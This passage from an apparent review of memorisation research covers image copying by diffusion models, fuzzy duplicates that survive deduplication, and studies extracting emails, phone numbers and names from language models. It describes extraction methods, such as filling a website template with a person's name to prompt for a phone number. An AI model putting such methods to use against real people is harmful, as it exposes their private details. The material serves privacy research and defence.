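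Ordinary users can also trigger copies without knowing any training caption. Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had deduplicated its training data. About 1.2% of the pictures had a similarity score above 0.5 with their closest training image. Some were false matches between simple textures, but the team searched only about 40% of the training data, so they also missed copies. One user had asked for a flower made of fire, and the picture matched a photograph of orchids whose caption didn't mention fire.

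A diffusion model may reproduce a memorised image in response to many different captions. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), the text encodings that trigger one memorised image can lie far apart. Blocking the original caption is therefore unlikely to stop the model from reproducing the image.

### Templates that survive deduplication

Some images repeat only in part. Online shops, for example, show the same photograph of a furnished room hundreds of times, with a different carpet each time. Webster found that models reproduce such a room almost exactly while the carpet varies, and calls the result a template verbatim. To find these copies, Webster searched LAION for the closest training image and masked out the part that varied.

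Webster's search took far less computing than the one by Nasr and colleagues because it used a shortcut. A memorised picture is already sharp after a single step of noise removal, while a new one is still blurred. Webster scored the captions of the 2 million most-duplicated images in this way and examined the top candidates closely:

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies | Copies of an image with another caption | Template copies |
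|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Webster writes in the text that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, but the table lists four. The figures for the last two models are minimums because Webster tried only prompts that had looked promising on Stable Diffusion 1, and only about 100 of those on Midjourney.

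Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, exact copies fell by 94% and template copies by 53%. According to Webster, deduplication does not remove template images because they are not similar enough as whole pictures, even though their unchanging part repeats many times. They resemble the flight advertisements in C4, where only the city and date change.

Deduplication may not be the only cause of the drop in exact copies, because the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 also changed the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers. Kim and No (2026) explain why the encoder matters in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. The version 1 encoder always produces 77 embeddings, filling unused places by repeating the marker that ends the prompt. The embedding of that marker summarises the whole prompt. All the captions that earlier studies had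 found to trigger copying were under 40 tokens long, so the image model received more than 30 near-copies of the summary for each one.

Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy a training image. Blanking out the embeddings of the words left the pictures largely unchanged, but blanking out the end marker and the filler that pads short prompts destroyed them. Using an exclamation mark as filler and hiding the end marker stopped most of the copying without harming image quality. Version 2.1 no longer uses the end marker as filler, and Kim and No think this is much of the reason it copies less. Because deduplication was introduced at the same time, comparing the two versions cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

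### The Stable Diffusion 3 test

A fairer comparison changes only the training data. Esser, Kulal and colleagues at Stability AI made such a comparison while preparing the data for Stable Diffusion 3, and describe it in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024).

They first computed an SSCD embedding for every image and grouped similar images into 16,000 clusters. Within each cluster, a program took each image in turn and marked as duplicates all other images whose similarity to it was above the cut-off. It skipped images that were already marked, so one image from each group of copies remained. Searching only within clusters requires far fewer comparisons, but it misses copies that fall into different clusters.

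Esser and colleagues measured the benefit of deduplication by training two small models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They removed only exact duplicates from the first model's training data, but also removed near-duplicates, those with an SSCD score above 0.5, from the second's. They then repeated the attack by Nasr and colleagues, generating 500 pictures for each of 350,000 captions of heavily duplicated images and using the same comparison by tiles. They counted a caption as a suspected case of copying if at least ten of its pictures were nearly identical. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected cases fivefold, and the number also fell clearly when they required larger or smaller groups than ten.

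This is the best evidence that removing near-duplicates reduces copying in image models, because both models had the same design and neither was trained on exact duplicates. But Esser and colleagues counted prompts that kept giving the same picture, and did not check the pictures against the training data. They also chose the 350,000 captions with the same SSCD cut-off they used to remove near-duplicates, so the test covered only the images that deduplication had targeted, much as the 400-character test by Kandpal and colleagues covered only long passages.

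The tile comparison probably also misses templates. It uses the worst-matching tile, so two pictures of the same room do not count as identical if the carpet differs. A model could keep producing the room without raising the count.

The test also does not measure Stable Diffusion 3 itself, which is far larger than the models in the experiment. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically looked for memorisation in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another recent family of image models. Most of what researchers know about copying still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022.

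### Copying one region of an image

Templates are one case of a wider problem, in which a model can copy part of a training image and make up the rest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this local memorisation in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*. It is similar to a language model repeating a short training passage inside otherwise new text.

Measures that compare whole images often miss copying of only part of an image. Chen and colleagues show pairs of generated pictures that copy the same region of a training image, but one scores above the usual SSCD cut-off of 0.5 and the other below it. The pictures in each pair differ meaningfully only in the part that the model made up.

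Researchers generated 16 images for each of 300 prompts known to cause copying and labelled the results by hand. An earlier detector, which measures how strongly the caption changes the model's noise prediction, worked less well on partial copies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 93% of whole-image copies and 63% of partial ones using only the first step of noise removal, and 100% and 95% using 10 steps.

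The team also found a way to locate the copied region. Diffusion models compute attention scores, which measure how much each patch of the picture draws on each token of the prompt. In the last step of noise removal, copied patches draw heavily on the marker that ends the prompt, while the patches of a new picture hardly use it. Weighting the detector by these scores raised the share of partial copies it caught at the first step from 63% to 73%.

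López Amado and colleagues produce a similar map with a different method, computing the critical scale for each part of an image with and without the caption. In one template image, the two values differed greatly for the room but hardly at all for the changing curtain pattern. On 24 template images and 94 ordinary training images, averaging over the parts separated the two groups with a score of 0.993, compared with 0.879 for a single value computed over the whole image.

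Both methods find copied regions after training. Finding them before training would mean comparing parts of images across the dataset, but the deduplication methods that developers have described compare whole images. A hundred different photographs with the same logo, or a hundred different banners with the same person's face, would still be dissimilar as whole images. Webster also often saw patches of training images reappear in a different place in a generated picture.

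### Portraits tied to a name

For a private person, the greater worry may be a recognisable likeness that copies no particular photograph. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images of a person a model needs before it can draw that person's face from the name alone.

They took 400 celebrities and 400 politicians with very different numbers of images in LAION. To count the images of each person, they searched the captions for the name and used face recognition to check that the person was in the picture, which was so in only about 60% of cases. They then generated 1,000 portraits per name and measured how closely the faces matched the real ones. Arranged by number of training images, the scores stay near zero and then jump. The jump marks the threshold:

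| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 images | 234 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 images | 369 images |

Verma and colleagues suspect that politicians have a lower threshold because more of their pictures show them alone. Only six of 706 images of Cacee Cobb, a television personality, showed her alone, and the model could not draw her well. The researchers attribute the higher figures for version 2.1 to its different text encoder.

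As a check, 15 volunteers rated how well generated faces resembled 40 of the celebrities. Their ratings agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases.

These figures are averages for groups of well-known people, not safe limits for any one person. The study compared different people instead of retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person, so it assumes that every face is equally easy to learn. Counting images by name can also miss some pictures of a person. The actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images under that spelling, well below the threshold, yet the model drew her recognisably. She had another 12,177 under her earlier name, Thandie Newton, which the text encoder represents almost identically.

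Deduplication does little against this kind of learning. It can remove extra copies of one portrait, such as Ann Graham Lotz's, but 300 different photographs with the same name in their captions are not duplicates. Similarly, the model in the Hubble experiment learned the facts that the biographies shared, even though each was worded differently.

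## Why altered copies and short details escape removal

Deduplication removes only text that the program counts as a copy. It can therefore miss a paragraph whose copies differ by a few words, or a phone number that recurs on unrelated pages.

### How much an altered copy counts

A fuzzy duplicate is a passage repeated with a few tokens changed. Some websites seem to produce them on purpose. Lee and colleagues found two notices in C4 that apologise for a late review in almost the same sentences, but one site describes its staff as "unwavering" and the other as "unshakable".

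Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies add to memorisation. They had a language model write 200 canaries of 100 tokens each and set half aside for comparison. They inserted each of the other 100 into an out-of-copyright book ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. The team then trained an existing model, in most runs GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, for one pass over the books, which totalled 8.8 million tokens, and used membership inference to distinguish the inserted canaries from those set aside.

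To compare altered copies with exact ones, they repeated the experiment with one exact copy, then two, and so on up to ten. This shows how many exact copies produce the same membership score as the altered set. If that number is v, each altered copy is worth

ρ = (v − 1) / (10 − 1)

exact copies. The formula subtracts one because the original is always among the ten. In one run with ten tokens replaced, v was 6.36, so each altered copy was worth 5.36/9, or about 0.6 of an exact one. The averages over five runs were as follows (a membership score of 0.5 is chance):

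| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Membership score | Worth of one altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure is that a fuzzy duplicate can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact one, which roughly matches the row for five changed tokens. Models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results. Even with half the tokens replaced, a copy counted for 0.13 to 0.19 of an exact one in all four model families.

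Copies damaged in other ways also kept part of their worth. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens left a copy worth 0.83. Deleting 20 of the 100 tokens, so that no more than four in a row stayed intact, left it worth 0.38. Shuffling a passage so that 10% of its token pairs swapped order left it worth about 0.53. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each earlier token matters to the next one, learns to skip the inserted noise, but they did not test this.

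Membership scores show that a passage left a trace in the model, but not that it can be extracted. The team therefore also gave a larger GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the first 75 tokens of each canary and scored the similarity of its continuation to the true one from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.47 after ten exact copies, 0.35 when the nine altered copies each had five changed tokens, 0.30 when they each had ten, and 0.19 after a single copy. Altered copies clearly help extraction, though the advantage shrinks faster than the membership scores suggest. Even after ten exact copies, the model completed only 5 of 100 canaries exactly when given 50 tokens.

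The team gave small models extra training on a few million tokens instead of training them from scratch on trillions, so the membership scores would probably be different in a commercial model. How much an altered copy adds to memorisation compared with an exact one should carry over better, since this hardly changed when the team varied the learning rate or doubled the model's size. All the canaries had 100 tokens, however, so the experiment does not measure what happens to a changed phone number.

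### Wording and meaning

Shilov and colleagues found little sign that models treat two sentences as repeats because they have the same meaning. When they replaced ten tokens with words that suited the context, the altered copy counted as 0.65 of an exact copy. When they put ten random words in the same places, which often made nonsense of the passage, it still counted as 0.54.

Paraphrases of the canaries by three chatbots counted for 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34 of an exact copy in how much they added to memorisation. The highest figure came from the chatbot that stayed closest to the original wording, keeping on average 29 of its four-token runs, against 8 for the chatbot with the lowest. A copy with 15 random tokens in it counted for 0.43, more than any paraphrase. The models mostly memorised the tokens that the copies had in common.

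This helps to explain the Hubble experiment, in which personal details could still be extracted from models trained on reworded biographies. A reworded biography presumably keeps the same name and email address, so those details repeat exactly while the surrounding text changes.

Exact wording may matter less as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for 1,000 web documents and for altered versions of them, including translations into Chinese, French and German. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models they were consistently more alike, and Kazdan and colleagues conclude that texts with the same meaning increasingly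 act like exact duplicates in training.

The two results are compatible, because Shilov and colleagues tested no model above 2.7 billion parameters. They warn that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning. But similar gradients do not show that a model trained on a French text could reproduce the English one. The question matters less for phone numbers and email addresses, since translation leaves them unchanged.

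### What survives in a cleaned corpus

Fuzzy duplicates can remain common even after deduplication. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut its size by about half. It still contains over 700,000 passages of 100 tokens that occur at least 1,000 times each.

The team picked 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies, searched a twentieth of the dataset for altered versions, and scaled up the counts to estimate totals for the whole dataset. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further versions that differed by no more than 14 token edits, and more than 20,000 that differed by up to 50. The team deliberately chose heavily repeated passages, so the figures do not describe a typical sentence. Some were software licences with small differences in formatting. Others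 came from Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which share a template and differ only in the name and a few facts.

They then estimated how many versions of each passage would survive the removal of repeated 50-token runs. About 2,500 would remain within 20 edits of the original, and about 6,000 within 30. If each version within 20 edits counts for at least 0.3 of an exact copy, as the experiments suggest, the 2,500 together would count for at least 750 exact copies. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the team compared each version only with the original passage, and a real deduplication program would also remove some versions for matching each other.

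Changing a few tokens in each copy can be enough to get a repeated passage past a filter that removes repeats of 50 tokens or more. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token passages in books ten times each and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. The membership score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 when the repeats each had four tokens changed, and 0.59 for a single copy. Whether the altered copies pass the filter depends on where the changes fall. If one token is changed in each of the passage's four 25-token stretches, the longest possible unchanged run starts just after the first token of one stretch and ends just before the last token of the next, which makes 48 tokens. Every copy would therefore pass the filter, with almost no loss of memorisation.

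The researchers tried this because they wanted writers to be able to plant hidden "copyright traps" in their work and later find out whether a company had trained on it. Ordinary deduplication would remove identical traps. Altered copies also arise unintentionally. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated passages had at least one further version with four or fewer tokens replaced, and 10% had as many altered versions as exact copies. Studies that relate memorisation to the number of exact copies in the Pile will therefore have undercounted the repetition of some passages.

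A model may still complete a passage after every exact copy has been deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first half. They removed every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they instead removed any stretch of text that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages, the model completed about 1%.

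Some of the 40% were never memorised, because a model can continue a counting sequence without having trained on it. In other cases, the data still held near-duplicates or shorter pieces of the passage. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on datasets built to contain no long run from a chosen text, and the models learned to complete it anyway. One of their methods was to train on many shorter pieces of the text. They tried only six texts, and ordinary web pages are not built this way. Still, a model can learn a whole passage from a dataset in which a program finds no match of the chosen length.

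### Why the minimum is 50 tokens

The obvious remedy is to look for shorter matches. Lee and colleagues considered this when they chose their minimum of 50 tokens. For each length, they computed the chance that a passage of that length also occurs elsewhere in the dataset. Matches shorter than ten tokens are common and account for 90% of tokens. Beyond about ten tokens, this chance levels off. They then read a sample of 25-token matches and found none in which two documents had arrived at the same words independently. They doubled 25 to 50 to leave what they call an exceptionally large margin for error.

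The margin was meant to avoid deleting text that merely looks copied. It is sensible for that purpose, and it misses few licences and advertisements because they are usually much longer than 50 tokens.

A much lower minimum would wreck the data. Take this invented sentence:

*At the end of the day, one of the most important things is to get in touch with us, so call Joan Pickering on 01632 960 417.*

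With a minimum of five tokens, the program would find "at the end of the day", "one of the most important" and "get in touch with us" in many other documents and cut them here. That would leave something like "things is to, so call Joan Pickering on 01632 960 417". If no other page has Joan Pickering's number, it stays, while the common phrases around it are removed. If other pages do have it, the program would remove the number from all but one of them, as a privacy officer would want, but it would also remove most of the dataset.

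An intermediate minimum match length is not much better. The evidence from Lee and colleagues would support a minimum of about 25 tokens, but a line with somebody's name and phone number is usually shorter than that. Shilov and colleagues considered a minimum of 20 for SlimPajama, but it would still leave thousands of altered versions of each of their passages, and they expect it to remove a good deal of useful text.

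### One contact line on ten pages

Suppose that ten websites mention Joan Pickering. One page belongs to a village hall, another to a choir, a third to a charity, and so on. Each has 300 words and they have nothing in common except one line of eight words:

*Call Joan Pickering on 01632 960 417 today*

For MinHash, a 300-word page has 296 runs of five words. Only four of them lie entirely within the shared line, so two pages together have 296 + 296 − 4 = 588 distinct runs, of which they share four. Their Jaccard index is

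J = 4 / 588 ≈ 0.007

Two pages of this length would have to share 264 of their 296 runs to reach the usual cut-off of 0.8. Under the banding formula, the chance that the program considers this pair is below one in 10¹⁶ with FineWeb's fairly loose settings, and far smaller with Lee and colleagues' settings.

The search for repeated passages also fails, because the longest run the pages share is the contact line. That line is perhaps 15 or 20 tokens long, depending on how the tokenizer splits the digits, which is well short of the 50-token minimum. Neither program removes anything, so the model trains on Joan Pickering's number ten times in every pass through the data.

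A program that hashes single lines or paragraphs will find the line if it stands by itself on every page and every character is the same. But such programs often skip short lines, as the Tencent method and one of the FineWeb tests did. If the line is part of a longer paragraph, hashing the paragraph won't find it either, because the paragraphs differ.

None of the experiments on fuzzy duplicates tests exactly this situation, but one comes close. Shilov and colleagues cut the copies of their canaries into pieces of 20 tokens, about as long as the contact line, and scattered the pieces through the training data. Each cut-up copy still had 0.48 times the effect of an intact one on memorisation. Short pieces evidently contribute to memorisation even without the text that used to surround them.

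### Spelling variants and templates

Real contact details are less uniform than this. Another page may have the line "Call J. Pickering on 01632 960417 today". A reader recognises the same person and number at once, but the two lines have no run of five words in common, so even a program that compared only these lines would score them at zero. A developer can reduce the problem by stripping spaces and punctuation from numbers before comparing them. Names are harder, since nothing in the line shows whether J. Pickering is Joan or her brother James. The count of Thandiwe Newton's pictures went wrong for the same reason.

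The variants differ mostly in the name and the spacing, while the digits stay the same, so the number can be repeated across lines even when no two lines match. If models memorise what the copies share, as the experiments on wording suggest, then these lines reinforce the digits.

Templated pages turn the situation round, because there the surrounding text repeats and the personal detail changes. Consider a staff directory in which every page has the same 100 words except for a two-word name that appears in three places. Each appearance of the name affects six of the page's 96 five-word runs, which leaves 78 in common:

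J = 78 / (96 + 18) ≈ 0.68

That is below 0.8, so the program keeps both pages. If the pages have 300 words and the name still appears three times, J rises to 278/314, or about 0.89, and the program treats the pages as duplicates. Whether people's details stay in the training data then depends on how long the page's standard text is.

Whether deduplication removes a personal detail also depends on the method. If MinHash deduplication matches 500 directory pages, each about a different person, it keeps one page and deletes the other 499, including the names. This accidentally protects 499 people but leaves one arbitrary person's details in the data. A program that removes repeated passages instead deletes the standard text wherever it runs for at least 50 tokens without a break, but leaves the names and numbers because they differ between pages.

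Many templates have no stretch of fixed text as long as 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues give an example from C4, two pages that compare the cost of medical procedures and differ only in the hospital, the town and the treatment. Their longest shared stretch is about 22 words, so a search for 50-token runs would find nothing to cut. The edit similarity of the full pages is almost exactly 0.8, the threshold for removal, so pairs only slightly less alike would escape that test too.

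A surviving template does not by itself make the names in it easier to extract, because the repetition reinforces the standard text while each name still occurs on only one page. But if a model has learned the standard text well, the template may help an attacker, who can copy it from the website, fill in a person's name, and prompt the model to complete the phone number. No study so far has separated this effect from the effect of repeating the detail itself.

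### Private information without a fixed form

All of these cases assume that someone could recognise the detail on the page. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that much private information cannot be recognised this way, and that no method that cleans text by looking for certain strings can promise privacy.

They follow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in holding that privacy depends on context, particularly whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it was shared. A developer who puts a phone number on a software project's page expects other developers to use it. If a chatbot gives that number to a stranger, it breaks that expectation, even though the page was public.

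Part of their argument is that private information has no fixed form. Even an email address can appear as "first initial last name at gmail dot com", and somebody can spell out a social security number in words.

Private information also has no clear boundary. In the paper's main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting Alice's messages leaves both of Bob's in the data, and his question about custody reveals the divorce without mentioning it. A message next year that calls Alice single would also reveal part of the secret, so it is unclear which messages to delete.

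Brown and colleagues argue that information can remain private however many people know it. Hundreds of employees may know the number of a company credit card, for example, and it is still secret from everybody else. Brown and colleagues also cite the Panama Papers, the leaked records of offshore companies, which more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for about a year before publishing. A model trained on the journalists' emails could have learned the names of suspects or sources. Deduplication might not have prevented this, because the emails shared a subject but very little text.

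It can also be impossible to say whose information a personal detail is. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent his wife's social security number to a coworker to arrange insurance. She had never worked for Enron or written any of the emails. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers meant for the general public.

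One reply is that these difficulties don't matter for the details attackers value most. A fraudster needs an exact card or phone number, and these follow a few standard formats that a program can search for. On this view, Alice's divorce is a hard but separate problem.

The reply is partly right. Brown and colleagues accept that removing private strings works for information with a standard format that does not depend on context, such as a social security number written in digits. The experiments on fuzzy duplicates also support the reply. A number keeps its digits however people phrase the sentence around it, and the digits are the part a model is likely to retain.

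The form of a string does not show whether it is private. A customer-service number on a thousand web pages and a director's mobile number in a thousand internal emails look the same to a program and appear equally often. A rule that deletes every repeated number would remove the helpline, while a rule that keeps frequent numbers as public would keep the director's. Telling them apart requires knowing who was supposed to have each number, and that information is often missing from the text. The same is true of names, which are short and exact but appear in every kind of writing.

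An attacker may also not need an exact string. Someone trying to embarrass or blackmail Alice only needs to know about the divorce, which a model could state in its own words. If Kazdan and colleagues are right that capable models increasingly treat texts with the same meaning as repeats, ten differently worded messages about her divorce would reinforce one another, and a search for matching text would not detect the repetition.

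Brown and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing software could not recognise Bob's question as sensitive, but a current language model would easily connect custody with divorce. Their point that the text may not show who was entitled to know has held up better. It matters more as developers train models on data beyond public web pages. Shilov and colleagues mention health records and human conversations among the specialised data that companies now use.

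The reply is also a weaker argument for deduplication than it first appears. If attackers want exact strings in known formats, the sensible defence is to search the training data for strings in those formats, however often they occur. A deduplication program, by contrast, would find Joan Pickering's number only if at least 50 tokens around it, or most of the page, also appeared elsewhere in the data.

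## How often names, emails and phone numbers leak

A phone number that appears on ten unrelated pages can survive deduplication, as the contact line in the last section did. Several teams have measured how often language models then reproduce such details, with widely differing results. One study extracted a real email address or phone number from about one document in six, while another put the rate near 1% and attributed most of that to guessing.

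### Real identifiers from the Pile

In *Leak It*, Victor Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Maricato gave Pythia models the text just before each identifier, drew 32 continuations and checked whether any contained the exact identifier.

A raw count would include strings that a model produces in any context, such as the support address of a popular website. Maricato therefore repeated each query with an unrelated prefix, and counted a document as leaking only if the model produced its identifier after the true prefix but not after the unrelated one.

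By this measure, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model leaked the identifiers of 83 documents, or 16.6%. The rate rose steadily with size, from 5.6% for a model with 410 million parameters to 12.8% for one with 2.8 billion. The control ruled out about 6% of documents at every size, so common strings do not explain the increase. The largest model leaked email addresses more than twice as often as phone numbers (21.3% against 9.5%).

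Leaks were most common in code, markup and configuration files. The largest model leaked identifiers from 35.8% of these documents, compared with 12.1% of prose documents.

Maricato also tested whether the models could continue ordinary training text, and the difference between training and new documents came almost entirely from code. On GitHub code, the best attempt of the 2.8-billion-parameter model recovered 71% of the 5-grams in the rest of a training document, compared with 27% for new documents. On Wikipedia text, the gap was only about one percentage point. Models therefore seem to reproduce some email addresses and phone numbers from prose that they can barely continue, although the two tests used different documents. One would expect this if a contact detail recurs on many otherwise dissimilar pages.

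Deduplication made no measurable difference. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the deduplicated Pile leaked the identifiers of 14.0% of the documents, against 12.8% for the same-sized model trained on the original. Before applying the control, Maricato extracted 86 identifiers from the original model and 90 from the deduplicated one, 77 of them from both. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.52).

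Maricato warns that a test on 500 documents could miss a reduction of a few percentage points. The paired counts give a somewhat tighter estimate. Nine identifiers leaked only from the original model and 13 only from the deduplicated one, so the rough 95% interval for the change with deduplication runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 2.6 points. This interval accounts for the random choice of documents but not for variation between training runs, because there was only one model of each kind. The deduplicated model also trained on its data about one and a half times, which may have cancelled part of the benefit.

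### How much of this is guessing

Maricato's control does not detect correct guesses. If a page mentions Anna Keller of Brightwater Books, a capable model may well guess anna.keller@brightwaterbooks.com from the name and company, which an unrelated prefix does not contain.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much apparent leakage comes from cues like these. They tested three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, on text in 32 languages. The models had trained on mC4, a public web dataset, so the team could check which details were in the training data. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and took its most probable continuation.

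To measure how much of the answer the prompt gave away, they defined

overlap = (longest run of characters that the prompt and the detail share) / (length of the detail)

after removing spaces, punctuation and capital letters. For phone numbers they compared only digits. For email addresses they worked out the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, and averaged the two by length. The address of the invented Anna Keller would have an overlap of 1, because the prompt contains both parts in full.

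The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The prompts had already given most of them away:

| Detail | Number reproduced | Average overlap when reproduced | Average overlap otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only details with an overlap below 0.5, the rate fell close to zero in every language. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number or neighbouring extension that differed by one or two digits.

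Other prompts gave the models little more than a person's name, sometimes adding the phone number when seeking the email address, or the reverse. With these prompts, the largest model produced the right email address in 0.06% of cases and almost never the right phone number. Of its 172 correct email addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of which joined a first and last name.

The strongest evidence for guessing comes from details that were not in the training data. The team collected 16,826 of these and found that the models completed them about as often as they completed training details with the same overlap. If memorisation had contributed much, the models would have completed the training details more often.

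High overlap alone would not prove that the model guessed, because a model can memorise an address that it could also have guessed. There were also a few exceptions with low overlap. The largest model completed one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with 0.33, and guessing is an unlikely explanation for either.

Some of the email addresses in Maricato's 21.3% are therefore probably guesses. Phone numbers are harder to guess, but a fax number in the prefix can supply most of the digits, and 32 attempts make it easy to guess the last one. Guessing also weakens the comparison between the original and deduplicated models. Deduplication can't stop a model from working out an address from a name, so correct guesses would raise both models' leak rates and could hide a fall in memorisation.

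Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Luo and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, using the Pile's Enron emails. GPT-J completed 0.95% of the email addresses, while Maricato's similar-sized Pythia model completed 26.7% before the control. Names and company domains should make addresses at least as easy to guess in office email as in code, so guessing should not favour Maricato's documents so heavily.

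The kind of document probably matters more. Nearly a fifth of Maricato's sample was code or similar text, where a developer's email address may appear at the top of every file in a project. Taking the best of 32 attempts must also have raised Maricato's figure somewhat. Neither study applied the other's control, so it is unclear what share of the 83 leaks would still count with both controls applied.

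### Planting the same details more often

Researchers can avoid the problem of guessing by planting details themselves. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging how two sentences relate logically, and listing the personal details in a text.

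To this data they added 800 short records, each ending in an email address or phone number, and repeated each record between 1 and 50 times. After three passes through the data, they gave the model the text before each detail and checked whether its most probable continuation contained the detail. The table shows the share of details extracted, averaged over three training runs:

| Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
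|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each row uses different details, so some of the rise could reflect which strings the team assigned to each group. To rule this out, the team tested the same 50 strings at five frequencies in Gemma 2 2B. The model leaked none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten, 95% after 20 and 98% after 50.

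The rise in this experiment must come from memorisation rather than guessing, because the prompts were the same at every frequency. A model that could work out an address from its context would have succeeded after one copy as well as after ten.

The large differences between models depend heavily on how the team trained them. In a separate test, Noor and colleagues chose each model's training settings by its performance on the three tasks. With ten copies, the share extracted rose from 1.1% to 93.6% for Gemma 3 and from 0% to 95.8% for VaultGemma. The table therefore does not rank the models by safety, and the number of copies that makes a detail extractable in one training run is a poor guide to the number needed in another.

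The planted copies were identical records, so even the simplest exact-match filter would have removed them. The experiment shows what happens when repeats remain in the data, but not how often deduplication misses them. One of the three tasks also taught the models to write out personal details, which may have made extraction easier. Ten copies among 83,450 records is a much higher frequency than ten copies in a web corpus, and the Hubble experiment showed that higher frequency makes memorisation more likely.

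Membership inference was a poor guide to which details would leak, so a developer could not rely on it to identify the people at risk. Noor and colleagues scored each planted detail in three ways and checked how well each score separated the details they could extract from those they could not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, exposure and the model's loss each scored 0.69, and the third measure scored 0.54.

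### Names in court cases, emails and reviews

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, studied repetition that was already in the data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European Court of Human Rights cases, the Enron emails and Yelp reviews of health services. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt and used name-recognition software to find people's names, ignoring any that GPT-2 had also produced before fine-tuning.

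A model with 774 million parameters reproduced 23% of the names in the court cases, 14% of those in the reviews and 7% of those in the emails. For the court cases, an attacker who picked a name at random from the model's output would have about a 30% chance of picking one that was in the training data.

Lukas and colleagues found that leakage rose in proportion to the number of copies, so a name that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. This is a much slower rise than the third-power curve that Kandpal and colleagues found. Lukas and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered any kind of text and models trained from scratch, but they don't resolve the disagreement. Noor and colleagues also found a sharper rise. Prompting may explain part of that difference, since Lukas and colleagues counted names in free output while Noor and colleagues asked for a particular detail.

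Some names that occurred only once in the training data leaked too. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because a model can produce a common name by chance, and most names in the reviews were just first names. The software may also have missed other mentions of the same person, since it treats "J.D." and "John Doe" as different names.

### What changes under differential privacy

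Both teams also trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the finished model. Formally, a training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In practice, developers compute how each training example would change the model's parameters, shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size (clipping), and add random noise before updating the model.

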